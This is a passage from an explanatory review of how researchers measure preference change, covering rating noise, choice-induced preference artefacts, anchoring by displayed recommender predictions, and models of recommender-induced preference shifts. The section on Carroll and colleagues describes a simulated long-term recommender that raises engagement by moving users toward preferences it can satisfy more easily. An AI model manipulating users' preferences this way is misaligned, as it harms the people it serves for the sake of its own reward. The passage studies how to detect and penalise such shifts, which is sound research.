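Keswani and colleagues measured complexity by entropy, which is zero when only one feature counts and about 2.08 when all eight count equally. Among people with steadier answers, entropy fell from session to session, with correlations of −0.23 and −0.19. The researchers suggest that tired participants may have stopped looking at the less important features, or that people may have gradually worked out what they cared about, as Hoeffler and Ariely's account of constructed preferences would predict. We can't tell which from the choices alone. If fatigue is the cause, rules should be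 more complex at the start of each session and simpler toward the end, and the existing data could show whether they were.

A person who applies one rule throughout but makes fewer random errors with practice will also appear to simplify that rule, because random errors make irrelevant features look slightly relevant.

The evidence on the 153 people who were less steady on both measures calls for more caution. Keswani and colleagues report that the shift in these people's weights since the first session correlated at 0.74 with session number. But they calculate the shift by adding up squared changes, which are never negative, so the total cannot fall. Noise in the estimated weights would increase it even if a person's rule stayed the same.

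### Predictions that get worse

Keswani and colleagues trained a separate neural network on each person's answers. The error rate was 16 percentage points higher for people who were less steady on both measures than for people who were steadier on both. With GPT-2, an early language model that they trained on everyone's pooled answers, the difference was 5 points. Random error could produce both gaps without any drift, because no model can predict random error.

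Training a model on one session and testing it on later ones is more informative, because random error alone would keep the error rate level. For the people who were less steady on both measures, the error rate rose significantly in three of four such tests. In a regression for models trained on the first session, it started at about 24% for this group and 14% for the steadiest, then grew by roughly 0.8 and 0.4 percentage points, respectively, each time the number of comparisons since training doubled. Most of the gap between the groups was therefore there from the start, which looks like random error, but the slow rise looks like drift. Boredom could also produce the rise, if people answered more carelessly as the sessions went on.

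### Whether the changes last

Someone who has changed their mind should hold the new view for at least a while. *How Stable are Moral Judgments?* (Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong, 2022) gave people six dilemmas and asked them to rate, on a seven-point scale, whether someone should sacrifice one person to save five. They rated each dilemma three times, six to eight days apart. Between the first two rounds, 49% of the 288 participants' ratings changed, and 14% crossed the midpoint. People who had changed a rating once were more likely to change it again, and the odds of crossing the midpoint were about five times higher after a first crossing. Participants who said they had changed their minds after thinking or talking about a dilemma accounted for less than a fifth of the movement, so most of it was probably wavering. The retest correlation rose from 0.66 to 0.74 with repetition, so practice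 does make answers of this kind steadier.

Without a further round, researchers have to guess the cause from the content. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, did this with ratings of the kind companies use to train chatbots. They found 44 cases in which the same person gave the same exchange scores at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. They classed 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as measurement faults and one as a genuine but unsettled preference. One rater gave a chatbot's reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100, which Ghafouri and colleagues call a non-attitude because there is nothing in a greeting to have a view about. This is a sensible inference from the greeting, but a distracted rater with firm views on politeness could have given the same scores.

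### Why weeks of chatbot use need a matching control group

Boerstler and colleagues fitted rules to people's moral choices about kidney allocation at different times and found that a person's rules agreed on only 83% to 85% of cases within two weeks, with no chatbot involved. So if a study fitted rules before and after a month of chatbot use and they agreed on 80% of cases, it could not attribute all of the disagreement to the chatbot. Recruiting more people would not help, because shifts in opposite directions do not cancel out in this measure. Only a control group can show how much disagreement to expect. It has to answer the same questions on the same days and equally often, since a group that answered only at the start and the end would have less time to get bored, less practice, and fewer occasions to work out its views on kidney allocation.

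## Choice-induced preference change: how noisy ratings can imitate an effect

For more than fifty years, psychologists ran experiments to test whether choosing something makes people like it more, an effect they call choice-induced preference change. Part of the change they measured was an artefact of unstable ratings. A study that sorts people by whether they took a chatbot's advice can produce the same kind of artefact.

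### Rate, choose, rate again

The experiments began in 1956, when Brehm, in *Postdecision Changes in the Desirability of Alternatives*, asked 225 female students to rate eight products, including a toaster, a desk lamp and a portable radio, on a scale from 1 to 8. He told most of them that, as payment, they could choose one of two products they had rated. The experimenter boxed up the chosen product and put it with the student's belongings. The student then rated all eight products again, and learned only at the end that she would not get the one she chose. This sequence of rating, choosing and rating again became known as the free-choice paradigm.

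One group chose between products they had rated about a point apart and received no further information about them. When they rated the products again, the chosen product's rating rose by 0.20 points and the rejected one's fell by 0.66, so the gap widened by 0.86, an increase researchers call the spread. Brehm attributed it to cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of having taken something with faults and given up something with merits, which people relieve by revising their opinions of both. When he promised students a product as a gift instead of letting them choose, they did not come to like it more.

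Brehm knew that ratings are unreliable, so he used the products that were not part of the choice to estimate how much each rating would change through regression to the mean. Subtracting that amount raised the spread in this group slightly, to 0.92. But he also left out 48 students who had chosen the product they had rated lower.

### What a choice reveals

Chen and Risen argued in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences* (2010) that the ratings would spread apart even if choosing changed nothing. First ratings contain error, so a person who rates two items alike usually likes one of them a little more and will probably choose it. Her second ratings contain new errors, but on average they reflect what she liked all along, so the chosen item tends to come out ahead. The researcher then sees a gap that was missing from the first ratings and concludes that the choice created it.

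Suppose a woman's true rating is 7 for poster A and 6 for poster B. Each time she rates a poster, her rating is equally likely to be a point too low, correct or a point too high. The experimenter offers her a choice between the posters only if her first ratings are equal, so she must have given both a 6 or both a 7. These two cases are equally likely, so the first rating of each poster averages 6.5. She picks A, which she truly prefers, 80% of the time. Whichever she picks, her second ratings will average 7 for A and 6 for B.

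| She picks | How often | Change in the chosen poster | Change in the rejected poster | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | +0.5 | −0.5 | +1.0 |
| B | 20% | −0.5 | +0.5 | −1.0 |
| Average | | +0.3 | −0.3 | +0.6 |

The chosen poster rises and the rejected one falls, as in Brehm's experiment, although her preferences never moved. In general, if the first ratings are equal, the true difference is δ and the person picks the truly preferred item with probability π, then

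expected spread = πδ − (1 − π)δ = (2π − 1)δ.

The spread disappears if people choose at random (π = 0.5), because their choices then don't depend on what they like. It also disappears if the first ratings are perfect, because people would then like equally rated items equally (δ = 0).

Brehm's correction for regression does not remove this spread, because it predicts the second rating from the first alone and ignores the information the choice adds. Dropping the 48 students worsened the problem by removing the people most likely to have overrated the product they later turned down. Brehm defended the omission by noting that these students' ratings also tended to move toward their choice, but noise in the ratings would produce the same movement.

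The same reasoning applies when researchers measure choices instead of ratings. In an earlier experiment that Chen and Risen criticise, four-year-olds chose one item (A) over another (B), and then chose between B and a third item (C). They had rated all three equally. They took B only 37% of the time, compared with 53% for children who had been handed an item at random instead of making the first choice. The experimenters concluded that rejecting B had made the children like it less. But a child who prefers A to B can rank the three items in only three ways: ABC, ACB or CAB. B ranks above C in one of these, so if the children's choices matched their rankings, they should take B about a third of the time with no change in preference, which is close to the observed 37%.

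Izuma and Murayama (2013) tested this argument in *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm* by simulating people with fixed preferences. Ratings of the chosen items still rose relative to those of the rejected ones. This spread almost vanished when the simulated people chose between an item they liked and one they didn't, because those choices were predictable from the first ratings. Dissonance theory also predicts more spread after difficult choices. Researchers continue to report that pattern, for instance in *Choice-induced preference change under a sequential sampling model framework*, but it can't be used to distinguish dissonance from noisy ratings.

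The artefact can also be negative. Alós-Ferrer and Shi (2015), in *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm*, gave a counterexample to Chen and Risen's general proof that it is always positive, although the result holds when the first ratings are identical. In the poster example, suppose the experimenter offers the choice only when the woman has rated A two points above B. Her first ratings must then average 7.5 for A and 5.5 for B, while her second ratings still average 7 and 6. The gap shrinks from two points to one, and the expected spread is 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × (+1), or −0.6.

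Alós-Ferrer and Shi agree that the paradigm is flawed. But they argue that decades of positive results are still evidence of a real effect, because the artefact can bias results in either direction. The strength of that argument depends on the direction of the bias in the experiments people actually run.

### Choosing after the second rating

Chen and Risen measured this by asking 80 students to rank 15 art prints twice and to choose between the prints they had first ranked seventh and ninth. Half of the students chose after the first ranking and before the second. The other half chose after the second ranking and did not know the choice was coming, so any spread in their rankings could not have been a reaction to it.

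| | Spread when the choice came between the rankings | Spread when the choice came afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment (80 students) | 2.20 ranks | 1.75 ranks |
| Second experiment (100 students) | 1.94 ranks | 0.94 ranks |

In the first experiment, the two groups did not differ significantly. Chen and Risen then analysed the same data in the traditional way. They dropped the early choosers who had picked the ninth-ranked print and compared the rest with the entire other group, which produced a statistically significant "effect" of choosing (p = 0.046). In the second experiment, students made a single choice and expected to receive the print they picked, which should create more dissonance. About half the spread appeared before the choice, and the difference between the groups was borderline (p = 0.06).

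The artefact was clearly positive both times, so Alós-Ferrer and Shi's argument gives only weak support to the older results, at least for closely ranked items like these. The comparison could also understate the real effect. Students who choose straight after ranking may follow the ranking they have just made, which would increase the spread in the control group. Chen and Risen found little sign of this, as the choice contradicted the second ranking for 10% of the late choosers and 13% of the early ones.

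Earlier researchers had found a spread in patients with amnesia, and inferred that a choice can change people's preferences even if they don't remember making it. Chen and Risen point out that their late choosers, who also showed a spread, could not have remembered the choice because they had not yet made it. The spread in patients with amnesia may therefore not be evidence that choosing changed their preferences.

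### What remains after correction

Another solution is to use a choice that reveals nothing about people's existing preferences. In one experiment that Izuma and Murayama review, people believed they were choosing between two holiday destinations shown too briefly to read. The screen actually showed nonsense letters for two milliseconds, and the experimenters decided what each person had "chosen". People then rated those destinations more highly than before, but their ratings did not change when they were told that a computer had chosen. The artefact can't explain this result, but the evidence was weak because the effect was significant only on a one-tailed test.

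Other corrections work less well. One is the implicit-choice design, in which two items with equal ratings are never paired with each other. The experimenter pairs one with something better, so the person will probably reject it, and the other with something worse, so the person will probably choose it. The first analysis dropped cases in which people did not choose as expected. Izuma and Murayama object that this brings part of the artefact back, because the remaining choices still reveal something about what people like. They accept a second analysis, which kept every case and classed each item by whether the experimenter had meant it to be chosen or rejected. It also found a preference change.

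Izuma and Murayama pooled four corrected studies and found a standardised effect of 0.26, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.10 to 0.42. An earlier meta-analysis of 18 studies had found 0.61. In *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them*, Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman (2021) pooled 43 corrected studies, with 2,191 participants, and found an effect of 0.40, with an interval from 0.32 to 0.49. They found no evidence that publication bias explained the result. If the figures are comparable, the artefact accounted for roughly a third to three fifths of the older estimate. The rest appears to be real, provided that the corrections removed the artefact.

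There is less evidence that the change lasts. One team measured people's preferences immediately after the choice and again three years later. Izuma and Murayama note that the team reported a significant difference from the control condition only in the first measurement. They also doubt that the control condition was suitable for the later test, because people made the control choices three years after the others, and those choices may have been more or less noisy.

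### Lotteries with an obvious answer

Alós-Ferrer and Granic (2021), in *Does choice change preferences?*, asked whether merely having chosen something makes people choose it again. They used lotteries with real payouts, and got people to choose or reject a lottery for reasons that had nothing to do with taste. One target lottery paid £4.70 with a 32% chance and £1.50 otherwise. They randomly assigned some participants to see it beside a lottery with the same prizes but a lower chance of the larger one, so they should choose the target. The others saw it beside a lottery with a higher chance, so they should reject the target.

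After eight such choices, everyone chose between each target and a new lottery that was neither clearly better nor clearly worse. People who had chosen the targets earlier picked them 6.05 times out of eight on average, compared with 6.02 for people who had rejected them and 6.06 for a group that had never seen them.

In a step that resembles Brehm's, Alós-Ferrer and Granic excluded 132 of their 718 participants for choosing an obviously worse lottery at least once, which left 586. Such mistakes were about equally common in both groups, at 4.7% and 5.4% of choices, so the exclusions probably did little harm. An analysis of all 718 also found no effect, though it classified mistaken choices by what people picked rather than by the choice the random draw was meant to produce. The researchers had planned for 650 people, which would give them an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.2 SD, so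 they could easily have missed a smaller one.

This result conflicts less with the meta-analysis than it may seem to. Dissonance theory concerns choices in which people give something up, and nobody gives anything up by rejecting an obviously worse lottery. Alós-Ferrer and Granic say that they did not test choices with trade-offs. The lotteries also had exact odds and prizes, which leave people less room to revise their opinions than posters or holidays do. The conflict with the holiday experiment is sharper, because that choice involved no real trade-off either. But the holiday experiment measured hypothetical ratings, and its statistical support was weak. On balance, the evidence suggests that difficult choices have a modest effect on ratings, but gives little reason to think that choosing by itself changes what people will later pay for or pick.

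### Sorting people by what they did later

Researchers can create an apparent preference change by grouping people according to something they did after the first measurement, if that behaviour depends partly on what they already wanted. Accepting an AI's suggestion and chatting with it for longer are both behaviours of this kind.

Suppose everyone in a study first rates an electric bicycle 6, but half of them have a true rating of 7 and the other half have a true rating of 5. A chatbot then suggests buying the bicycle, which doesn't change anyone's preferences. Eighty percent of the first group accept the suggestion, and 20% of the second group do. When everyone rates the bicycle again, those who accepted average 0.8 × 7 + 0.2 × 5, or 6.6, and those who declined average 5.4. The company could report that customers who took the chatbot's advice liked the bicycle 0.6 points more afterwards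 and those who ignored it liked it 0.6 points less, even though the average for the whole group is still 6.

Matching people on their first ratings would not remove the false effect, since everyone in this example gave the same first rating. The effect comes from the part of their preferences that the rating did not measure.

Dropping participants can bias a result in the same way. Chen and Risen illustrate this with a classic experiment in which people who went through a severe initiation liked the group they were joining more than people who went through a mild one. The comparison is sound because everyone agreed to take part. If a quarter had refused the severe initiation, the people left would have been the keenest, and they would have liked the group more even if the initiation had no effect. A study that analyses only people who finished a long conversation with a chatbot has the same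 problem if those who are bored or unconvinced leave early.

Noisy ratings can also create false differences between groups of people. Beginners may rate bicycles less reliably than experienced cyclists, so their first ratings will reflect their preferences less accurately. Among people who accept the suggestion, beginners could then show a larger "change" even if the chatbot influenced neither group.

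The simplest remedy is to compare everyone assigned to the chatbot with everyone assigned to the control condition, whether or not they accepted a suggestion. To study only the accepters, a researcher can use Chen and Risen's design and make the same suggestion to the control group after its second rating. In the example, the control group's accepters would also have gained 0.6 points. If the chatbot's accepters had gained 0.9, only the extra 0.3 could be the chatbot's effect, and only if the same kinds of people accept the suggestion before the second rating as after it.

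## Displayed recommendations and the ratings users then give

Many shopping and streaming sites have shown users a prediction of how they will rate an item, such as 4.5 stars out of 5, and asked for their own rating after they tried it. Experimenters can randomly raise or lower the displayed number, so they don't need to sort people by whether they followed a recommendation. This avoids the artefact in the free-choice experiments. Users' ratings shift toward the displayed number, but it is much less clear that their liking for the item changes.

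### Altered predictions for television and jokes

The best-known evidence comes from three laboratory experiments. Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues first described them in *Recommender Systems, Consumer Preferences, and Anchoring Effects* (2011), and the journal version is *Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?* (2013).

In the first experiment described in the 2011 account, 206 people watched the same episode of a little-known sitcom and rated it from 1 to 5 in half-star steps. A control group saw no prediction and gave an average rating of 3.22. Everyone else saw an invented prediction of either 1.5 or 4.5, some before the episode and some between watching and rating. Some of those who saw it beforehand also read on the screen that the system was in early development and that its prediction was tentative.

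| When the prediction appeared, and how | Average rating after seeing 4.5 | Average rating after seeing 1.5 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the episode, plain wording | 3.48 | 2.78 | 0.70 |
| After the episode, plain wording | 3.43 | 2.88 | 0.55 |
| Before the episode, tentative wording | 3.08 | 2.83 | 0.25 |

The second experiment used a working recommender. It took 197 people's ratings of shows they knew and found each person an unseen show that it expected them to rate between 2.5 and 3.5. One group saw the true prediction, two groups saw it raised or lowered by 1.5 stars, and a control group saw none. Because people watched different shows, Adomavicius and colleagues compared the groups on a measure they call rating drift:

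rating drift = user's rating − unaltered prediction.

Nobody rated an episode twice, so rating drift does not measure change over time. One person's drift is mostly the recommender's error, so the effect of the display can be measured only by comparing randomly assigned groups. Average drift was +0.40 for people shown a raised prediction, −0.12 for those shown a lowered one, +0.13 for those shown the unaltered prediction, and +0.14 for those shown no prediction.

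The third experiment tested whether bigger changes to the predicted ratings have bigger effects. Sixty-one people rated 50 jokes so the recommender could predict their ratings of others, then read 40 more with a predicted rating beside each. Ten predictions were genuine, and the experimenters had moved the other 30 up or down by 0.5, 1 or 1.5 stars.

| Size of alteration | Drift when lowered | Drift when raised | Gap | Gap per star of difference |
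|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.23 | +0.07 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 1.0 | −0.41 | +0.28 | 0.69 | 0.35 |
| 1.5 | −0.53 | +0.53 | 1.06 | 0.35 |

The relation is close to linear, with ratings moving about 0.35 stars for each star of alteration. To keep the altered predictions on the scale, the experimenters reserved the largest alterations for jokes with middling predictions. But increases and decreases of the same size were applied to jokes from the same pool, so the gaps between the resulting ratings are still valid. The correlation between alteration and drift averaged 0.37 and varied widely between people, from −0.27 to 0.87, though with so few jokes per person some of that spread must be due to chance.

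In a later review, *Recommender systems, ground truth, and preference pollution*, Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues (2022) give 0.35 per star as the general figure and describe the effect as consistent across films, television, songs and jokes. The 2011 television results are smaller, though the direction may be consistent. A gap of 0.70 over a three-star difference in the displayed rating is 0.23 per star, and the 0.52 gap in the second experiment is 0.17 per star, about half the figure for jokes.

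### Anchors and arbitrary values

The 2011 account treats the displayed number as an anchor, a starting value from which people adjust too little. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman made anchoring famous in 1974 with questions of fact. When they first asked people whether the percentage of United Nations members that are African was above or below a given number, people's estimates were closer to that number. Anchors could matter more for preferences, because there is no correct answer to adjust toward.

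In *Coherent Arbitrariness*, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003) studied how anchoring affects people's preferences. They asked business students to treat the last two digits of their social security number as a price in dollars and say whether they would buy various consumer goods at that price. The students then stated the most they would pay, under a procedure that rewards honest answers. Students with higher digits offered more. According to the theory of coherent arbitrariness, a person's first valuation of something is partly arbitrary, but later valuations are consistent with it. Someone who overpays for an average bottle of wine because of a high number will offer even more for a better bottle. An economist who saw only the consistent later choices would infer a settled preference, even though an irrelevant number had set its starting level.

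An AI system that supplied the first number could therefore set a level that people then held to on their own. But the effect has not replicated well. Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis (2012), in *On the Robustness of Anchoring Effects in WTP and WTA Experiments*, repeated the procedure and found very weak anchoring for ordinary goods, whether people were buying or selling, and none for lotteries. Yoon, Fong and Dimoka (2019), in *The robustness of anchoring effects on preferential judgments*, note that results are robust for classic anchoring tasks but inconsistent for preferences.

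The recommender experiments don't depend on those replications. Nobody thinks a social security number carries information about wine, but a predicted rating is presented as based on the user's own tastes, so a reasonable person might give it some weight. The shift in ratings is therefore poor evidence for coherent arbitrariness, which concerns numbers that people have no reason to heed.

### Beside ordinary rating noise

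A prediction one star too high moves a joke rating by 0.35 stars and a television rating by about 0.2. These shifts are smaller than the changes people typically make when they rate the same film twice with no recommendation on display. Amatriain, Pujol and Oliver (2009), in *I Like It... I Like It Not*, found a typical difference (the root mean square) of 0.56 to 0.82 stars between such repeated ratings, depending on which ratings they compared. Nobody could therefore tell from a single rating that the display had moved it. The experiments detect the shift only by averaging over many ratings.

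The comparison is imperfect because people re-rating a film rely on memory, perhaps of something they saw years ago, while people in the experiments had just finished the episode or joke. The ratings in the experiments may therefore have contained less ordinary noise.

Engineers call this baseline the magic barrier, the error that even a perfect recommender would make. Said and Bellogín (2018), in *Coherence and Inconsistencies in Rating Behavior*, model each rating as a person's average rating for that film plus random error, and show that the barrier equals the standard deviation of that error. To estimate it, they surveyed 306 users of the film site Moviepilot, who gave 6,299 repeat ratings covering 2,329 films, and compared these with the users' earlier ratings on the site.

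Their formula, however, sets the barrier too low. It adds the squared distances of the two ratings from their average and divides the sum by two. Suppose someone gives a film 6 and later 8. The average is 7, each rating is 1 away from it, and the estimated error variance is (1 + 1)/2 = 1. But the squared distances from the average of two ratings usually add up to less than the squared distances from the person's true average. The standard correction divides by one instead of two, which doubles the variance and raises the estimated SD by 41%. Anyone who used the uncorrected barrier as a baseline would mistake some ordinary noise for influence. The formula can also err in the other direction, because the first rating could be old and some of the difference may be a real change of taste.

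### Liking, use of the scale, or deference

A raised rating could mean that the user liked the episode more, that she liked it just as much but gave it a different number, or that she deferred to a system she thought was well informed.

The timing result in the first experiment is the best evidence that the prediction did not change the experience of watching. A prediction shown after the episode cannot have affected how much people enjoyed it while watching, yet it moved ratings by 0.55 stars, compared with 0.70 when shown beforehand. Adomavicius and colleagues conclude that the prediction influences people as they form their rating, which is probably right for most of the effect. But with about 30 people in each group, the 0.15-star difference has a standard error of about 0.33, so the experiment could have missed a sizeable extra effect on the viewing itself. It also doesn't rule out a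 change in how people remembered the episode a minute later.

The tentative wording cut the gap from 0.70 to 0.25 stars, which gives some support to the deference explanation, because a disclaimer should make no difference if the displayed rating worked purely as a number. Adomavicius and colleagues point out that the effect was significant with the plain wording and not with the tentative one, but they did not report a test of whether the two gaps differ. Their means and SDs imply that the difference of 0.45 stars has a standard error of about 0.35, so it could easily be due to chance.

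In *Is seeing believing?*, an earlier experiment that also bears on deference, Cosley, Lam and colleagues (2003) had people re-rate films while looking at predicted ratings, some of which the experimenters had moved a point away from the person's original rating. People rated toward the prediction whether or not it was accurate, yet they could detect that a system was altering its predictions. To notice this, they must have kept some sense of their own opinion.

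Simple deference should also reduce the scatter of the ratings. If people average their own view with the system's and give the system's a weight of 0.35, their ratings should lie closer to a genuine prediction when they can see it, and the SD of rating drift should shrink by up to 35%. In the joke experiment, the SD was 1.07 when no prediction was shown and 0.97 when a genuine one was, a reduction of only 9%. This comparison is rough, because the ratings without a prediction came from about half of the participants and always from the last ten jokes. Still, the pattern looks more like a high number raising the rating and a low one lowering it, whatever the person first thought, than like people averaging their view with the system's.

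The displayed ratings may have changed how people used the rating scale rather than how funny they found the jokes. The joke experiment rules out one version of this explanation. If the displays had made someone more generous in general, all her ratings would have risen together, but each joke's rating followed the number beside it. She might still have translated "quite funny" into four stars beside a 4.5 and three beside a 2. Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Reducing Recommender System Biases* by varying how the prediction looked. They moved predictions for jokes up or down by one star and showed them in seven formats, including numbers, stars and graphical bars. The gap in ratings between jokes with raised and lowered predictions ranged from 0.45 stars, for a display with only two possible values, to 0.80, for a precise number.

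In their second study, the prediction and the user's answer each took either a numerical or a graphical form. The gap averaged 0.75 when the forms matched and 0.52 when they differed, so around 30% of the shift depended on being able to carry the displayed rating directly over to the answer. That part is hard to describe as a change in what users like. The other 70% remained when the forms differed, and could reflect deference or altered liking. Format mattered even more in other anchoring research. *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model* reports four experiments with 898 people, in which anchoring disappeared in the two that used a visual scale or a choice between two options.

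The 2022 review also reports that seeing other users' average rating shifted people's own ratings about as much as seeing a personal prediction, and that showing both shifted them no further than showing one. The effect therefore doesn't depend on people believing that the system knows their taste. The review also reports that when people received a list of top recommendations without ratings, their later ratings showed no detectable bias. Being told that something suits you is apparently not enough to produce the effect, at least on this measure. Many current recommenders show a video or product without a rating, so we cannot assume that they cause a shift of 0.35 stars per star.

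### Paying for songs

Displayed recommendations also influence how much people will pay. This suggests that people are not just being agreeable, since agreeing could cost them money. In a 2018 experiment described in the review, participants saw predicted star ratings for digital songs, which the experimenters had raised, lowered or left alone. They could then buy the songs by naming their own price, up to 99 cents. One extra star raised the price they would pay by almost 20%, even when they had to listen to a sample first. They could not have copied the displayed number, because they saw stars and answered in cents.

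This is the strongest evidence that the displayed numbers affect more than how people use the rating scale, but it doesn't show that the songs sounded better to them. A buyer pays for future listening, and someone who has heard a sample once may reasonably take a high predicted rating as a hint that she will come to like the song more. She would then have changed her belief about the song but not what she wants from music. The title of the 2013 article is a question about whether recommender systems manipulate consumer preferences. The experiments establish that displayed numbers change stated ratings and how much people offer to pay, and a change in liking is one of several possible explanations.

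### Would the shift survive a week?

A delayed rating would help to choose among these explanations. If people rated the same jokes a week later without seeing a prediction, a shift caused only by the display should have disappeared, as most of the inflated ratings of job features did within 15 minutes. The 2022 review calls for tests after delays of a day to a month, and notes that little research had considered whether the effect persists. *Longitudinal Impact of Preference Biases on Recommender Systems' Performance* follows biased ratings over time, but in a simulation. It found that a recommender that learns from biased ratings makes worse predictions later, which doesn't show whether a person's liking stays changed.

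Even a shift in ratings that lasted a week might not show a change in preference. Someone who gave a joke four stars may remember the rating better than the joke, and give the same rating again. A better test would have some participants see the prediction and hear the joke on the first day without rating it. If those shown raised predictions gave higher ratings a week later, they could not be repeating an earlier rating, though they might still be recalling the prediction.

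## What users would have come to want without the recommender

People's tastes change over months whether or not they use a recommender. Someone who watched cookery videos in January and football in June may have switched because of the recommendations or because a World Cup had started. To attribute the change to the recommender, researchers need to know what the person would have come to want without it, which nobody can observe. They can estimate it with a model or from a randomly assigned comparison group, but either way they have to decide what "without the recommender" means.

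### Predicting preferences under a new recommender

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) proposed a way to estimate a recommender's influence on users' preferences before a company releases it. The paper was mainly concerned with reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward over time. If the reward is long-term engagement, the software can get more of it by shifting users toward preferences that are easier to satisfy.

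In their model, a user's preferences at step t are a list of numbers, u, with one number for each feature of the content. Each item x has a matching list, and the item's value to the user is u·x, the sum of the products. If the features are comedy and news, a user with preferences (0.8, 0.2) gets 0.8 from a pure comedy clip and 0.5 from an even mixture. The recommender offers a selection of items, called a slate, and the user picks one:

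probability of picking x ∝ (share of x in the slate) × e^(β u·x).

β sets how consistently people pick what they like. When β is zero, their picks depend only on what the slate contains, and when it is large, they nearly always pick their favourite. A low β therefore represents response error.

Carroll and colleagues train a neural network on records of past slates and choices. The network estimates a user's current preferences from the user's history, and the formula converts that estimate into a prediction of the next choice. Training adjusts the network until its predictions fit the choices people made. To test a new recommender, the researchers have it supply a slate. They then use the trained model to simulate the user's choice, add that choice to the history and repeat the process. Averaging many runs gives a predicted path for the user's preferences.

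Measuring a recommender's effect on users' preferences requires a baseline for how those preferences would have developed without it. Ideally, the baseline would come from a user who could see all the available content and had full control over how their own preferences developed. No such user exists, so Carroll and colleagues substitute a recommender that picks content at random and call the resulting changes natural preference shifts. These shifts estimate drift if random content is a fair stand-in for having no recommender.

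Existing users pose a further problem because earlier recommendations have already influenced them. Starting a random recommender today would show how their preferences would change from now on, but not what those preferences would be if they had never used the old one. A second network therefore infers a user's likely starting preferences from their later choices, and the simulation runs forward again from there.

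### Measuring the gap

The distance between the two paths is

D = sum over all steps of the expected value of (u_rec·x − u_nat·x),

where u_rec is the user's preferences under the recommender being tested, u_nat is the preferences they would have had under the random one, and x is the item they picked. Suppose a recommender has moved someone to (0.2, 0.9) who would naturally have been at (0.6, 0.5). If they pick a pure news item, it is worth 0.9 to them now but would have been worth 0.5, so D rises by 0.4. If they pick a comedy clip, D falls by 0.4, although the gap between the two sets of preferences is the same. D is therefore not a distance in the ordinary sense. It measures how much better the chosen items suit the person the user became than the person they would have been, and changes in opposite directions can cancel out.

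To discourage such shifts, Carroll and colleagues added two terms to the recommender's reward. One measures how much the user would have valued the chosen items under their initial preferences, and the other does the same for their natural preferences. The researchers gave all three terms equal weight and tested the result on simulated users who started with similar preferences. They designed these users to choose more consistently in two other regions of the range of possible preferences, so a recommender could get more engagement by moving users there. The table gives total values over a simulated run, and the last column is the second column minus the fourth.

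| Recommender | Value to current preferences | Value to initial preferences | Value to natural preferences | D from natural shifts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 3.70 |
| Long-term | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 8.58 |
| Short-sighted, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 3.10 |
| Long-term, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 0.71 |

The long-term recommender produced the most engagement, but the items it recommended would have had negative value to the same users if their preferences had shifted naturally. The penalty removed most of the gap between engagement and this value. Carroll and colleagues describe the resulting drop in engagement as slight, but it was about 30%, from 7.49 to 5.28.

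These figures come from a test in which the researchers knew the true rules governing the simulated users. A company would have only the network's estimates, which were less accurate. For the long-term recommender without a penalty, the estimates imply a D of 3.53, compared with a true 8.58. For the version with the penalty, they imply 1.54, compared with a true 0.71. The estimates still ranked the two recommenders correctly, but they missed more than half of the shift caused by the worse one.

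The simulation shows that the method can work if people behave roughly as the model assumes. It does not show that real recommenders shift preferences in this way, since Carroll and colleagues deliberately built a setting in which shifting them would benefit the recommender. The simulated users also had to pick something from every slate, so they could not get bored and leave. And because β multiplies u in the choice formula, researchers cannot tell from choices alone whether someone has come to want football more or has become more consistent about choosing it. The method avoids this ambiguity only by assuming that researchers already know how people turn preferences into choices. In *A survey on the impact of AI-based recommenders on human behaviours*, Pappalardo, Ferragina and colleagues (2024) similarly say that simulations in general are easy for other researchers to reproduce, but rest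 on heavy assumptions and are poor at revealing unexpected effects.

### Is random content neutral?

A random recommender can change what people want even though it has no aim. In the simulation, users adjusted their preferences toward whatever they expected to see next, so a random feed influenced them too. It moved their preferences in the opposite direction from the other recommenders.

A random feed reflects the platform's catalogue. If a third of the videos are about football, about a third of the feed will be too, and the natural preference shifts measured with it will include the influence of whoever uploaded those videos. Someone with no recommender would search for things, ask friends or do something else. Random content is useful for isolating the effect of selecting items, but it is a poor guide to what people would want without the platform.

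Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, leave the choice of baseline open. They propose limiting how far an AI system may move people's preferences away from where a reference policy, π₀, would have taken them. If θ is a person's preferences and d is a measure of distance, the gap at time t under the system's actual policy π is

Δ(t) = d(average θ at time t under π, average θ at time t under π₀).

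The total influence is the sum of Δ(t) over the whole period. Kanwal and Tran would cap this sum with an influence budget, B, and also cap Δ(t) at every step.

The answer depends heavily on π₀, the baseline against which the recommender is compared. Suppose a group's average interest in football rises from 5 to 7 out of 10 during a year with a recommender. It might have reached 6 with random videos, 5.2 with only the accounts people chose to follow, and 6.8 with the previous version of the recommender. The gap is 1, 1.8 or 0.2 points, respectively. A company deciding whether to release an update needs the 0.2-point figure, and a regulator asking how recommenders have changed public taste needs something closer to the 1.8-point figure. Kanwal and Tran suggest that minimal intervention may be a suitable baseline in some cases, while an AI tutor might be better compared with a human one. They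 also note that leaving people alone is a bad standard when their preferences are already on a harmful course, as in addiction. That concern is about which changes are permissible, not whether a change occurred.

The formula has other weaknesses. When θ is a score such as a rating, comparing averages hides gross change, because increases and decreases cancel out. The cap on Δ(t) limits the size of the gap, which could still jump from zero to the maximum in one step, although Kanwal and Tran present the cap as a limit on the speed of change.

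Distances are also never negative, so sampling error accumulates. If the weekly difference between two groups' average ratings has a standard error of 0.1 points, chance alone will add about 0.08 points to the total each week, or about 4 over a year. A real gap of 0.05 points that lasted all year would add only 2.6. A researcher could estimate how much of the total is noise by calculating the same total for two groups that both used the reference policy.

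### Taste and display at Netflix

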